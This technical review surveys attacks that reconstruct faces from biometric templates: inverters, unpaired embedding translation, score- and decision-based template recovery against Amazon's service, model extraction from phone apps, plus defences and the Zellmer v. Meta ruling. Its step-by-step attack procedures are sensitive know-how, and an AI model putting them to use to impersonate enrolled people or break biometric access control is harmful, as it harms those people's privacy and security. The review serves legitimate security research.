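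Light fine-tuning barely hindered the attack. An inverter for a public network works almost as well on a version that a vendor has fine-tuned with 15,000 photographs, even though nobody else has that version's weights. The heaviest fine-tuning cut the same-image rate by about four fifths, to 7.13%, which is well above the 1% that strangers' photographs would produce.

The number of photographs may matter less than how much of the network the vendor retrains. The largest fall came when the team began retraining a third block. Adding another 11,000 photographs and training that block for longer made little difference. The experiment can't fully separate the two causes, because each step that retrained more of the network also added photographs.

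The pattern fits the comparisons between models. A vendor that trains from scratch gets a new arrangement of the numbers in its templates, while one that fine-tunes a public network inherits the old arrangement and gradually moves away from it. Tangari and colleagues express this as a bound. If fine-tuning shifts a template y by δ, the output of the inverter G changes by at most a fixed multiple of that shift:

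|G(y) − G(y + δ)| ≤ L |δ|

The constant L depends on the inverter's weights. A small shift can therefore only cause a limited error in the reconstruction.

### Extractors outside the attacker's list

A vendor might also train its own network or buy one privately, so the attacker's list would not include it. To simulate this, the team always used the inverter for ResNet50 and gave it templates from four other extractors, which also produce 2,048 numbers. The table shows the results when the attacker's photographs included other pictures of the enrolled people.

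| True extractor | Identification | Same-image test | Same-person test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (correct guess) | 28.1% | 45.4% | 41.7% |
| ResNet50V2 | 18.20% | 25.07% | 16.34% |
| ResNeXt | 13.43% | 18.01% | 12.20% |
| DenseNet | 7.86% | 15.76% | 10.09% |
| SENet50 | 4.94% | 9.01% | 5.52% |

This is the clearest measurement of how much a private extractor protects against an attacker who has only a template. In the same-image test, SENet50 accepted 92.0% of reconstructions made with its own inverter, but only 9.01% of those made with an inverter built for a different extractor. The rate fell to 2.95% when the preprocessing also differed.

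The attack still did better than chance in every case. A random choice would identify 0.3% of people, and the threshold lets through 1% of strangers. The team attributes the relatively good result on ResNet50V2 to its design being a close variant of ResNet50's. Similar training photographs seem to matter less, since the attack was least successful on SENet50, which was originally trained on the same collection as ResNet50.

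It's not clear why a similar design should help, since even networks with the same design can arrange their templates differently. Either these older networks share something besides their design, or the inverter used broad features of the templates that don't depend on the order of the numbers. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so a vendor's private extractor may not leak at the same rate.

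### Small images, old extractors and short lists

The reconstructions in these experiments are only 64 by 64 pixels, far smaller than those from StyleGAN3. The extractors are also older and less accurate than those in current use, and the team measured success only at a lenient false match rate of 1%.

Newer tools, such as better face generators, would mostly help an attacker who has guessed the hidden model correctly. They can't make up for a wrong guess, because the inverter would be built for a different arrangement of the template's numbers.

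Thousands of pretrained models are now available to download. A list that long makes each guess harder but is more likely to include the right model. Nobody seems to have repeated the guessing experiment with so many models, or with modern face extractors that all use similar designs and training photographs.

### Later face studies

Most later work on faces, including *LBFTI*, lets the attacker query the extractor that produced the template.

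*GMoE-FTI* comes closest to the situation that Tangari and colleagues studied because it tested its attack on seven extractors that the attacker never queried. At the same false match rate of 1%, the attack passed 35% to 47% of same-image tests and 19% to 21% of same-person tests on these extractors.

One of the paper's ablation tests makes this success even harder to explain. Replacing the weights on the five mapping networks with a simple average reduced the same-image rate on AdaFace's templates from 47.32% to 1.13%. The attack therefore depends on recognising something familiar in those templates, though none of the five networks can invert them alone. An independent replication, preferably on an extractor unrelated to any public one, would show whether vendors need to worry about this.

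In *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) fed face templates into two public image generators that normally take templates from CLIP, a general-purpose image model. When they first translated the templates with a linear map fitted on 3,500 pairs from 350 people, the generators produced realistic faces that matched the originals on 76% to 83% of seven simple attributes, such as glasses and beards. Without the map, the output did not look like a face, and agreement on the attributes fell to about the level of two unrelated people.

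The team also searched a collection of templates using written descriptions such as "a photo of a man". With the map, the search was about as accurate as one using the public model's own templates. Without the map, it did no better than chance. An attacker who had the right tools but no pairs to connect them to the templates therefore could not learn even basic facts such as a person's sex.

### Translating templates without pairs

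An attacker may be able to find such a map without pairs by comparing the overall shape of two collections of templates. Suppose each template from a public model consists of two numbers, and the attacker runs a large set of photographs through that model. About 60% of the resulting templates lie near (1, 0) and 40% near (0, 1). In the stolen database, 60% lie near (0, 1) and 40% near (−1, 0). The attacker doesn't know who any of these people are, but can match the groups by size. This shows that the hidden model's templates are the public model's rotated by 90 degrees.

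The method works only if the templates form a lopsided shape. If the two groups were the same size, a mirror image would fit as well as the rotation. If the templates were spread evenly around a circle, every rotation would fit, and a larger database wouldn't help.

The idea comes from machine translation. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) built bilingual dictionaries without translated texts by aligning the lists of numbers that represent each language's words. For some languages, their method did better than methods that used such texts.

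In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to models that turn passages of text into lists of numbers, which serve much the same purpose as face templates. Their attacker has a stolen database of these lists and knows only that they represent English text. The attacker can't query the hidden model, but can run a different, public one.

Their method, vec2vec, trains one network, F, to translate from the hidden model's format to the public one, and another, H, to translate back. Training has several goals:

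- Another network tries to tell translated lists from genuine ones, and F and H learn to fool it.
- Translating a list there and back should return the original, so that H(F(x)) ≈ x.
- Lists that were similar before translation should be similar afterwards.

The last two goals matter because a translator could produce realistic lists that belong to the wrong texts. When the team removed either goal, the translator failed completely.

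The vec2vec experiments measured how often each translated list was closer to the correct text's list than to those of 8,191 other texts. Across 20 combinations of models, this happened in 82% to 100% of cases. Six of those combinations were easy because the two models' lists already matched almost perfectly without translation. The models in these six share a design called BERT and probably inherited a common arrangement from it, much as the fine-tuned face extractors did from ResNet50. In the other 14 combinations, almost nothing matched without translation.

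The team translated a set of company emails, then used an existing inversion tool to recover some of their content. With the best combination of models, the output revealed information about 80% of the emails, as judged by a language model.

The attack needs a lot of stolen data. In one combination, accuracy was 92% with a million stolen lists and 81% with 50,000, but only 1% with 10,000. The attack also works less well when the stolen data differs from the attacker's own. Excluding the easy combinations, translators trained on questions and Wikipedia text matched between 1% and 60% of medical records correctly. Training is unstable, so the team ran it several times from different starting points and kept the best result.

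A simpler method may need less data, because it has fewer numbers to set. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) replaces the networks with a linear map. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) uses it to translate between recordings of different people's brain activity, in the following steps:

1. Sort each collection into clusters.
2. Match the clusters across the two collections by comparing how similar each cluster is to the others in its own collection.
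3. Use the matched clusters as landmarks to find an approximate partner for every item.
4. Fit a rotation to these provisional pairs, then use it to find better partners, and repeat.

The last step is the same calculation that McNeely-White and colleagues used on face templates. The difference is that they had real pairs.

### Whether it would work on faces

Researchers have tried this kind of alignment on other biometrics. *On the invertibility of a voice privacy system using embedding alignement* (2021) applied it to templates of speakers' voices. Thebaud, Le Lan and Larcher (2024), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Alignments for Spoofing Behavioral Biometrics*, attacked voice and handwriting systems. Their attacker can't query the hidden extractor but knows its architecture, so the attacker trains another extractor of the same design and looks for the rotation between their embeddings.

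The paper describes its results as promising, but the earlier handwriting attack it builds on achieved almost nothing without queries. That attack succeeded in 87.48% of attempts with query access and 21.07% without, and the system's threshold was so lenient that it accepted about 20% of ordinary impostors.

No published study appears to have translated face templates without pairs, but there is good reason to think it might be possible. Rotations fitted on real pairs work well between face extractors, so a suitable map exists and the attacker only has to find it. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) also found, in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, that non-linear maps added little.

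The main obstacle may be the shape of the data. Text falls into topics of very different sizes, which gives the collection a distinctive shape. Face extractors learn to push different people apart, and according to *GMoE-FTI*, one of them, SphereFace+, was designed to spread templates evenly over a sphere. The more evenly an extractor spreads its templates, the less shape there is to align. But face templates probably vary much more in some directions than in others, and groups such as men and women may form clusters, so some shape should remain.

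The stolen database would also have to be large enough. If the attack needs as many face templates as it does text embeddings, a single office's database would be far too small, but a national identity scheme's would be more than large enough. The mix of people could also make the attack harder, because a company's employees and the people in an attacker's internet photographs would have different distributions of faces.

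Anyone could test this with two public extractors and two sets of photographs that have no people in common. The lack of a published result may mean that nobody has tried, or that people have tried, failed and not reported it.

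## Experiments in which the system returns only a score or a decision

A vendor can hide the templates as well as the model, so that anyone who submits a face learns only how well it matches an enrolled person, or only whether the system accepts it. An attacker then has no template to invert. But even without any leaked data, the attacker can claim to be an enrolled person, submit one face after another to the live system, and work out that person's template from the scores or decisions.

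Some systems show the similarity score to the person using them. *The Many-faced God* (Tan, Zhou and Li, 2021) describes a self-service machine at a Chinese exit and entry bureau that displayed the score to 16 digits, and an app that displayed it to four. Developers use the score for debugging on site. Online face comparison services usually return a confidence score to the business that calls them, and the business may pass it on to users.

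### Why enough scores locate a template

Modern extractors generally scale every template to length 1. The cosine similarity between a submitted template x and the enrolled template y is then simply

s = x · y

The score is the projection of the enrolled template y onto the submitted template x, or how far y extends in the direction of x. Suppose templates have three numbers and the enrolled one is (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). A face with the template (1, 0, 0) scores 2/3, which is the first number, and a face with the template (0, 1, 0) scores 1/3, which is the second. Since the enrolled template has length 1, the third number must be 2/3 or −2/3, and one more query determines which.

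Any 512 faces with linearly independent templates will work, even if they don't line up with the axes like this, because they give 512 linear equations, enough to solve for a template of 512 numbers. If the system reports distances instead, one extra query makes the equations linear. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2025), in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, recovered templates this way with 512 or 513 attempts each, and all of them were close enough to the originals to pass.

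An attacker can often stop much sooner. In the example, stopping after two queries and setting the third number to zero gives (2/3, 1/3, 0), which already has a similarity of 0.745 to the real template. Tan and colleagues attacked a version of FaceNet with templates of 128 numbers. With 60 queries, the recovered template was on average 0.022 away from the real one, and the system would accept anything within 1.28. Twenty queries were enough to pass every time, and two were enough in 40% of cases. The team chose the threshold to match FaceNet's published accuracy, not a stated false match rate, so a stricter system would take more queries to pass.

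These calculations require the hidden extractor's templates of the submitted faces. An attacker with query access can get them, for example by buying access to the same online service that the operator uses. An attacker without query access can use a public extractor's templates instead, because similarity scores from good extractors roughly agree, as those from models A and B did for Anna and Ben. The calculations then give the victim's template in the public extractor's format, which an existing inverter can turn into a face. The attacker thus uses the scores to translate between formats, which would otherwise require image-template pairs.

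How well the attack works depends on how closely the substitute model agrees with the hidden one. When Tan and colleagues hid a FaceNet model that produces 512-number templates and used the 128-number version as the substitute, the average error was never below 1.026. It was lowest at 34 queries and then rose, presumably because further scores added more disagreement than information. They concluded that the attacker still had a good chance of getting in, but they measured the error in the substitute's format and did not report how often the hidden model accepted the result. The reconstructed faces did not look like the victims. Against this early attack, hiding the model and refusing to return templates helped considerably.

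### A fixed set of one hundred faces

Kim, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Scores Tell Everything about Bob*, made the attack work on commercial services without knowing anything about their models. They prepared a set of human-like face images whose templates, in a public model, are nearly at right angles to one another. These angles keep errors small, whereas two similar faces would get almost the same score, and solving the equations would then magnify any error.

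The attacker submits the same 100 faces for every victim, whatever the answers, so the attack is called non-adaptive. It then has three steps:

1. Convert the confidence scores into cosine similarities, s, using a curve fitted in advance.
2. Estimate the victim's template in the public model's format as ŷ = A⁺s. The rows of A are the public model's templates of the 100 faces, and A⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which gives the shortest template that best fits the scores.
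3. Turn ŷ into a face with an inverter for the public model.

The attack succeeded in more than 20% of attempts on Amazon's CompareFaces and more than 96% on the open-source extractor CosFace, across three test collections. The team also attacked the commercial services Face++ and Kairos. Earlier score-based attacks needed more than 50,000 queries.

Amazon does not disclose its extractor's design, so this experiment tested a model that is actually concealed, whereas most inversion experiments use public models as stand-ins. The 20% success rate was at Amazon's default confidence threshold of 80 out of 100. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack at 99, the threshold Amazon recommends for law enforcement, and succeeded in at most 0.33% of attempts.

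They then used a public extractor as the target to find out what was going wrong. With the target hidden, the reconstructions had an average similarity of 0.33 to the enrolled faces. This rose to 0.46 when the attacker used the target itself instead of the substitute. A perfect inverter and better-chosen query faces would have raised it to 0.64. Concealment therefore lowered the similarity by about 0.13, and the attacker's imperfect inverter and choice of query faces lowered it by about 0.18.

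The better-chosen faces follow the directions in which real templates vary most. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) show in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* that if templates were spread evenly over all d directions, a template reconstructed from k scores would have an average similarity of about √(k/d) to the original, or 0.44 for 100 scores and a template of 512 numbers. Because real templates are concentrated in fewer directions, 100 scores can give a much closer reconstruction.

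*Breaking High Confidence* combines these faces with a new inverter and a correction for the difference between the two models. To calculate the correction, the attacker has the target system compare the 100 faces with one another. These 4,950 comparisons are made only once, however many victims there are, and Amazon's batch search can make them in 100 calls. The attack costs about 20 US cents in fees for the first victim and 10 cents for each additional victim.

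At the threshold of 99, Amazon's system accepted 92.80% of the reconstructions on LFW, 95.24% on CFP-FP (frontal and profile photographs of celebrities) and 96.87% on AgeDB. At the default threshold, it accepted almost all of them.

The team also attacked public extractors at a false match rate of 1 in a million, which is much stricter than in most inversion experiments. The attack succeeded in 76.83% of attempts when the target was the attacker's own public model. It succeeded more often, in 89.27% and about 85% of attempts, against two hidden extractors with the same network design and related training photographs, because their templates were even more concentrated in the directions that the 100 faces cover. The success rate fell by more than half, to 32.63%, against a hidden extractor with a different design, training collection and loss. Hiding an extractor therefore gave no protection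 here when it resembled public ones.

Two things limit what the Amazon result means for enrolled people. The reconstructions barely resemble the victims, even when their confidence scores exceed those of genuine photographs, so they would get an attacker past the software without revealing what the victim looks like. The attacker also has to see scores for someone else's enrolled face. In the experiment, the researchers supplied the target photographs, but a real attacker would need a business that passes the scores on or an insider who can read the service's raw responses.

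### DarkerBB: searching by score alone

*Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* presents DarkerBB, a search that needs no public substitute model. *Darker than Black-Box* (2021) had already recovered recognisable faces from similarity scores alone.

DarkerBB builds each face by adding a mixture of 1,024 eigenfaces to an average face:

I = μ + Ec

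Here μ is the average face, E contains the eigenfaces and c contains their weights. The search starts from the average face. At every step, it picks a random change u and submits the faces given by c + u and c − u. It then moves c towards whichever scored higher, in proportion to the difference between the scores. Because a poor start can trap the search, it makes ten runs of 500 steps and continues the best one for another 15,000.

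The attack takes 20,000 steps, or 40,000 queries, for each victim, though elsewhere the paper gives the total as 20,000 queries. The attacker needs neither the architecture nor the weights and never sees a template, but the system must return the raw cosine similarity.

The researchers tested DarkerBB on ArcFace and FaceNet, treating both as hidden. They used a form of the same-person test, in which they replaced one photograph in each same-person pair from a standard set with a reconstruction and measured how accurately a recogniser could still tell same-person pairs from different-person pairs. The table shows the results when ArcFace was the target.

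| Judged by | Image used | LFW | AgeDB | CFP-FP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | Reconstruction | 99.78% | 98.10% | 98.14% |
| ArcFace | Real photograph | 99.83% | 98.22% | 98.41% |
| FaceNet | Reconstruction | 92.23% | 82.00% | 83.23% |
| FaceNet | Real photograph | 99.18% | 91.55% | 95.74% |

These percentages are higher than the attack's success rates would be, because half of the pairs show different people and contain no reconstruction, and because the researchers refitted the threshold with the reconstructions included. FaceNet could have scored its 92.23% on LFW while rejecting 15% of the reconstructions. Still, ArcFace's results for the reconstructions were almost the same as for real photographs.

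Searching for longer mainly helps against the system being probed. ArcFace's scores kept rising up to 45,000 steps, but FaceNet's levelled off after 20,000 to 25,000 and sometimes fell, so the search had begun to exploit features specific to ArcFace. *Breaking High Confidence* reports that DarkerBB has a success rate of only 0.49% with 100 queries, even with a lenient threshold.

### Recovering a template from yes or no

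Rahimi and colleagues attack a system that returns only a decision. They assume the attacker can bypass the camera and the extractor and submit any list of numbers to the part of the system that compares templates. An attacker who controls the sensor might be able to do this.

Suppose the system accepts every template within a distance T of the enrolled one. The accepted templates fill a sphere with the enrolled template at its centre, and the attacker has to find that centre:

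1. Submit templates of strangers' faces until one passes. This takes about 100 attempts at a false match rate of 1%, and 1,000 at 0.1%.
2. From that template, move a distance of 2T in a random direction, which leads outside the sphere.
3. Submit the point halfway between the accepted and rejected templates. Repeat with the half that still contains the boundary, 20 times in all.
4. Do the same in 513 directions, then solve for the point that is equally far from all 513 boundary points.

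The last step works like finding the centre of a circle from three points on its edge. For the points (6, 2), (1, 7) and (4, 6), the centre (x, y) is equally far from the first two only if y = x + 1, and from the first and third only if 2y = x + 3. Both equations hold only at (1, 2). Neither equation includes the radius, so the attacker needs only a rough idea of the threshold.

The search takes 20 × 513 = 10,260 attempts. Including the attempts needed to find the first accepted template, the average total is 10,360 at a false match rate of 1% and 11,260 at 0.1%. The recovered templates were almost exact.

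The team generated pictures with the Vendrows' search over StyleGAN's input, which requires query access to the extractor. They tested the attack on 300 people from LFW. The table's rows separate the results by whether the attacked system holds the original enrolment photograph or another one, and by whether it uses the same extractor.

| Photograph | Extractor | ArcFace, 1% | ArcFace, 0.1% | FaceNet, 1% | FaceNet, 0.1% |
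|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Another | Same | 96.3% | 77.3% | 99.3% | 95% |
| Same | Different | 85.3% | 69% | 80.3% | 48.6% |
| Another | Different | 80% | 55% | 65% | 33.6% |

The paper's headline figure, that reconstructions pass more than 98% of the time, comes from the top row, but the bottom row applies to an attacker who wants to enter a different company's system.

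After the first step, the attacker can get into the original system by resubmitting the stranger's template that passed. The other 10,000 or so attempts are needed to recover the victim's exact template, and from it a picture. An attacker could not follow this procedure in front of a camera, because it tests arbitrary lists of numbers that need not correspond to any face. An inverter might turn them into approximate faces, but the errors would blur the boundary that the attacker is trying to find. The attack uses only the system's decisions, so it also applies to protected templates if the system matches them as accurately as ordinary ones.

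In October 2026, the same researchers extended the method to systems that use cosine similarity, where the accepted templates form a cone instead of a sphere (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*). They also used a pretrained face generator to provide information about what real templates look like, which cut the number of queries by more than 80%. The same cut would reduce the earlier total to roughly 2,000 queries.

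### Rate limits, rounded scores and monitoring

An operator can slow all these attacks by limiting attempts. The table shows how long each would take against one person if the system allowed five attempts a day.

| Attack | Answer returned | Queries per victim | Time at five a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, approximate template | Score | 20 | 4 days |
| *Breaking High Confidence* | Score | 100 | 20 days |
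| Rahimi and colleagues, from scores | Score | 512–513 | 3.4 months |
| Rahimi and colleagues, from decisions | Decision | 10,360–11,260 | About 6 years |
| DarkerBB | Score | 20,000–40,000 | 11–22 years |

A daily limit therefore stops DarkerBB and the original decision attack in practice, but only delays an attacker who can see scores and has a good substitute model. Locking the account after a few failures would be more effective, since nearly all of the 100 prepared faces will fail to match. The limit has to apply to each enrolled person rather than each customer account, because an attacker could spread the queries over several accounts, and many businesses have legitimate reasons to submit thousands of faces.

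A lock that counts only consecutive failures would not stop the second stage of the decision attack, because an attacker who has a template that passes can submit it after every failure to reset the counter. Such a lock and a strict threshold each obstruct the first stage. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, the first stage takes about ten times as many attempts as the rest of the attack.

Rounding the score offers little protection. When Tan and colleagues rounded the reported distances to two decimals, the average error after 60 queries rose from 0.022 to 0.066, still far below the threshold of 1.28. *Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems Against Composite Face Reconstruction Attack* (2020) likewise found that rounding did not stop an attack that evolves a face by trial and error. A decision is the coarsest possible score, but an attacker can recover the lost precision by repeated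 halving. For an attacker who can inject templates, returning decisions instead of distances raises the number of queries needed from 513 to about 10,000.

Withholding scores is still worthwhile, particularly because the cheap attacks on commercial services depend on them. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* objects that returning only decisions may conflict with the right to an explanation under European law, which services usually meet by giving a score. Even if that is right, a service could explain a decision to the person concerned without sending a precise score after every attempt. Adding random noise to the scores also weakens the attack, but it reduces accuracy somewhat.

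Monitoring works best against attacks that search, such as DarkerBB, because each query is a slight variation on the last and several studies have shown that providers can detect such sequences. The non-adaptive attack produces no such sequence, because its 100 faces are all different and do not depend on the system's answers. A provider could check whether the same 100 faces are submitted against one enrolled person after another, but an attacker could prepare a new set for each victim. It would be simpler to flag any enrolled person against whom dozens of dissimilar faces are submitted.

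A vendor can also make its model less like the public ones. *Breaking High Confidence* tested its attack on an extractor trained to work at unusually strict thresholds. This training distorts the distances between faces relative to public models. At a false match rate of 1 in a million, the attack succeeded 0.13% of the time, compared with 41.33% against an extractor trained to spread its templates more evenly. The attacker used the same public substitute both times. An attacker who used a leaked copy of the first extractor as the substitute would avoid the mismatch, so this defence relies on keeping the weights secret.

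## What deployed systems show about keeping a model secret

How long an extractor stays secret depends largely on where it runs. A vendor can keep it on its own servers and return only results, but selling it in a development kit or building it into a phone app gives every customer a copy, even if the copy is encrypted.

### Development kits and paid services

The usual black-box attacker could get query access by buying a vendor's development kit. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), a study of the models inside Android apps, reports that Face++ charged between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for a licence that works offline. A supplier can't tell how many devices use such a licence or who owns them. The study also reports that a kit for locating facial landmarks cost $10,000 for up to 10,000 devices under the other kind of licence, which requires each device to check in with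 the supplier.

An attacker may not have to pay for a licence, because developers usually ship the licence file unprotected inside the app. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which different companies were using the same licence. One licence appeared in the apps of 12 companies, which the team took as a sign of illegal use.

Even if a kit returns only a similarity score, it computes the template on a device the attacker owns, so the attacker may be able to read the template from memory.

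A paid online service exposes much less of the model, because the weights never leave the vendor's servers. Sun and colleagues found 1,341 phone apps that called remote models from Google, Amazon or Baidu, but none used them for security-critical tasks such as face recognition or liveness detection (checking that the camera sees a live person). Developers ran the models for those tasks on the phone. The search covered only the three companies' software, so it would have missed apps that send photographs to the developer's own servers.

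### Models inside phone apps

Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, and found that 1,468 of them stored models on the device. To detect encryption, they measured the randomness of each model file, since encrypted files are almost indistinguishable from random data. In 602 apps (41%), the models had no encryption, so anyone could copy them out of the app package. Among apps with models, 26% of those on Google Play protected them, compared with 66% of those on 360 Mobile Assistant, one of the Chinese stores. Companies that sell models seem to take more care. Of the apps that used software from SenseTime, a large Chinese supplier, more than 79% had protected models.

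Encryption protects a model in storage, but the app has to decrypt the model to run it. The team therefore ran apps on their own phones and searched memory for the decrypted model. They chose 82 apps and got the model to run in 29. Many of the others needed a local phone number or bank account, or would not install. The team recovered models from 18 of the 29 apps (62%, though the paper gives 66%). Because apps often share models, these 18 cases affect 347 apps. One lending app encrypted each model, packed them into an archive and encrypted that too, but the team still recovered the models.

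It is less clear how many of these models were face extractors. At most 294 of the apps offered face recognition. That figure adds up the totals for eight software frameworks, so it may count some apps more than once. The paper lists the functions of 15 extracted models, ten of which process faces: four track a face, two detect one, two apply filters and two check liveness. None of the 15 is listed as a face recognition model, although the abstract includes face recognition among the uses of the extracted models. The study is therefore good evidence that the protection around commercial face software often fails, but weaker evidence that anyone can extract the part that makes templates.

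An attacker who has inverted a template could still use a copy of a liveness model to test in private whether the reconstructed face would pass the check before trying it on a real system. Of the two liveness models that the team extracted, one was in use in 18 apps and the other in 17.

*DEMISTIFY* (Ren and Zuo, 2024), a later tool, isolates the part of an app that runs the model and generates a script to operate it, without searching for readable weights. This worked on 1,250 of 1,511 leading Google Play apps (83%). If the model is an extractor, the script gives the attacker query access, which is enough for most black-box inversion attacks.

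Other researchers have had less success. *THEMIS* (2025), a paper on watermarking models, tried Sun and colleagues' approach on several apps and failed to extract nearly half of the encrypted models. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, describes a study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. According to the review, more advanced techniques, such as reading a model from memory, work in the laboratory but often fail on real apps.

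Encryption makes extraction harder, but the vendor has to keep the model safe on every phone for as long as its templates remain in use. Attackers who extract the model from one phone can share copies of it.

Some of the vendors seem to accept this. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 vendors whose models had leaked, and five replied. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models. One of the two assumed that malicious users might eventually obtain some model data, but not in a form they could use in practice.

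Model files in phone makers' own software are also exposed. For *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), Agyemang, Asante and colleagues gathered 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems. More than half came from firmware images that Apple distributes publicly, and the rest from an older iPhone and a jailbroken virtual device. They classed 368 as storing unencrypted weights. That figure is an upper estimate, because the test for readable weights also accepted some samples in which every number was the same.

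The collection includes files from face models in Vision, Apple's image-analysis software, but those models may only find or track faces. Agyemang and colleagues also did not try to invert any templates. Their work is more relevant to how long old versions remain available. One image they downloaded, iOS 12.5.8, still contained five models with unencrypted weights. A vendor can't withdraw a version that people have already downloaded, so an attacker with an old stolen database may still find the extractor that matches it.

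### Tests on commercial face recognition

Few published attacks have targeted a commercial system. Mai and colleagues summarise an early one that used only similarity scores and achieved 73% acceptance at a false match rate of 1%. The attacker had the matcher compare a set of face images with one another, then arranged the images in a space where distances reflected the scores. The attacker then located the victim's template in that space by having the matcher compare it with the same images.

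The method succeeded in 72% of attempts against an academic matcher, so the commercial matcher's secret design made no visible difference. Both results may overstate the attacker's success, because the training and test photographs came from the same collection of portraits, FERET. The commercial matcher also relied on local features of the face, so the result is weak evidence about today's neural networks.

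*Breaking High Confidence* (August 2026) is the best test of a modern commercial extractor. Kim and colleagues also measured how much each of their improvements to the 2024 attack contributed. The table shows how often Amazon's service accepted the reconstructions on LFW at three confidence thresholds, from the default of 80 to the 99 recommended for law enforcement.

| Attack | 80 | 90 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
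| 2024 attack, repeated | 21.13% | 9.27% | 0.33% |
| With a correction for the difference between models | 70.89% | 48.98% | 2.83% |
| With better-chosen query faces | 99.60% | 97.37% | 46.68% |
| With both | 99.67% | 98.20% | 56.10% |
| With both and a new inverter | 99.90% | 99.83% | 92.80% |

The team accessed Amazon's service in March 2026, when it was running a model announced in December 2023. The rise from 0.33% to 92.80% came entirely from better methods, since Amazon's model was as secret in the last row as in the first. A vendor that had tested its service against the 2024 attack at the strictest threshold would have had good reason to think it was safe until the next attack appeared.

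Updating the model may not help much either. In the 2024 paper, the attack succeeded 27.0% of the time at the default threshold, compared with 21.13% when Kim and colleagues repeated it. They suspect that Amazon had replaced its model in between. If so, the update reduced the success rate by only about a fifth.

The experiment favoured the attacker. The researchers supplied the enrolled photographs, saw the scores, and submitted the reconstructions as image files, with no camera or liveness check. They did not attack any real deployment. The result shows that Amazon's extractor measures likeness in much the same way as public models do. But the researchers had no stolen template, so they did not test whether an attacker could invert one taken from Amazon.

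Tests with a physical camera have used public extractors. The tablet test described earlier used ArcFace, although the title of Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's second paper refers to "real face recognition systems". They mention an earlier team that ran reconstructed faces through a commercial liveness detector without first capturing them with a camera.

No published test seems to cover the whole attack on a commercial product, from a stolen template to a reconstructed face that gets past the camera and a liveness check.

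### The BioStar 2 leak

In August 2019, Noam Rotem and Ran Locar, who worked with the review site vpnMentor, found an exposed database belonging to BioStar 2. vpnMentor's *Data Breach in Biometric Security Platform Affecting Millions of Users* (2019) describes BioStar 2 as a web-based smart lock platform that administrators use to control who can enter a building. Suprema, which makes it, is one of the vendors that say nobody can recover a usable face from their templates. According to E-Commerce Times' *28M Records Exposed in Biometric Security Data Breach*, the researchers found the leak on 5 August and contacted Suprema two days later, and the leak was closed on 13 August.

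Biometric Update's *Millions of unencrypted biometric fingerprint and face records exposed to web* reports that 27.8 million records, or 23 gigabytes, were exposed. These included more than 1 million fingerprint records, facial recognition data, and unencrypted usernames and passwords. E-Commerce Times adds that users' images were exposed along with the facial recognition data. One affected customer was Adecco Belgium, a temporary employment agency. Hunton's *Belgian DPA to Further Investigate Data Breach* reports that the leak included about 2,000 of its employees' fingerprints, and that the Belgian data protection authority intended to investigate.

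The reports leave some doubt about whether the facial recognition data consisted of templates, because Biometric Update also refers to "facial images". If it did, and the photographs showed the same users, the database contained the image-template pairs that a translation attack needs. However, Suprema says its face recognition uses infrared. If the templates came from infrared images and the photographs were ordinary ones, the pairs would have matched less well, and an attacker might have needed more of them.

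There seems to be no public record of anyone inverting a face template from BioStar 2. An intruder would often have had no reason to, because anyone whose photograph leaked could be recognised from it. The researchers also reached customers' administration panels, and an intruder who did the same could presumably have granted themselves access to a building without impersonating anyone.

The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that inversion is rare. If a system accepts a reconstructed face, it logs an ordinary successful match, and neither the operator nor the victim has a reason to investigate. Even if they discovered the intrusion, they might not be able to tell whether the picture came from a template or from social media. Someone who inverts a template just to identify a person leaves no trace in the system. But there would also be no reported cases if criminals had never bothered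 with inversion because photographs and passwords are easier to get.

### The ruling in Zellmer v. Meta

A US appeals court has accepted the claim that face templates can't be reversed. The case concerned Tag Suggestions, a Facebook feature that proposed names for the people in uploaded photographs. Mintz's *String Of Numbers Or Identifier* (2024) explains that Facebook turned each face into a string of numbers called a face signature and compared it with the stored templates of users who had opted in. If nothing matched, Facebook deleted the signature. In this report's terms, a face signature is a template that the system doesn't keep.

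Zellmer did not use Facebook, but friends had uploaded photographs of him. He sued under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get consent before collecting biometric identifiers. According to Perkins Coie's *Biometric Identifiers Must Identify*, the act allows damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation.

On 17 June 2024, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for Meta, Facebook's owner, holding that the act covers only data that can identify a person and that face signatures cannot. The court reasoned in part that "No one—not even Facebook—can reverse-engineer the numbers" to learn about a person, as quoted in Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024).

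The court relied on a declaration by a Facebook product manager. The passage that Mintz quotes assumes that the numbers can't be reverse engineered, and concludes that people who don't use Facebook are therefore anonymous to the company. Zellmer countered with evidence that signatures can predict age and gender. The judges replied that such predictions don't identify anyone, and noted that the system had once matched Zellmer to a woman. But a signature that can predict a person's gender even some of the time carries information about that person.

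The inversion experiments make the court declaration hard to believe. By 2024, NbNet's inversion of FaceNet templates, which used only the extractor's outputs, had been public for seven years. "Not even Facebook" is the least plausible part, because Facebook had the architecture and weights and could make as many image-template pairs as it wanted. Nobody appears to have published an inversion of Facebook's own signatures, so the experiments don't strictly refute the declaration, but they do mean it needed to include a reason why Facebook's extractor would be an exception.

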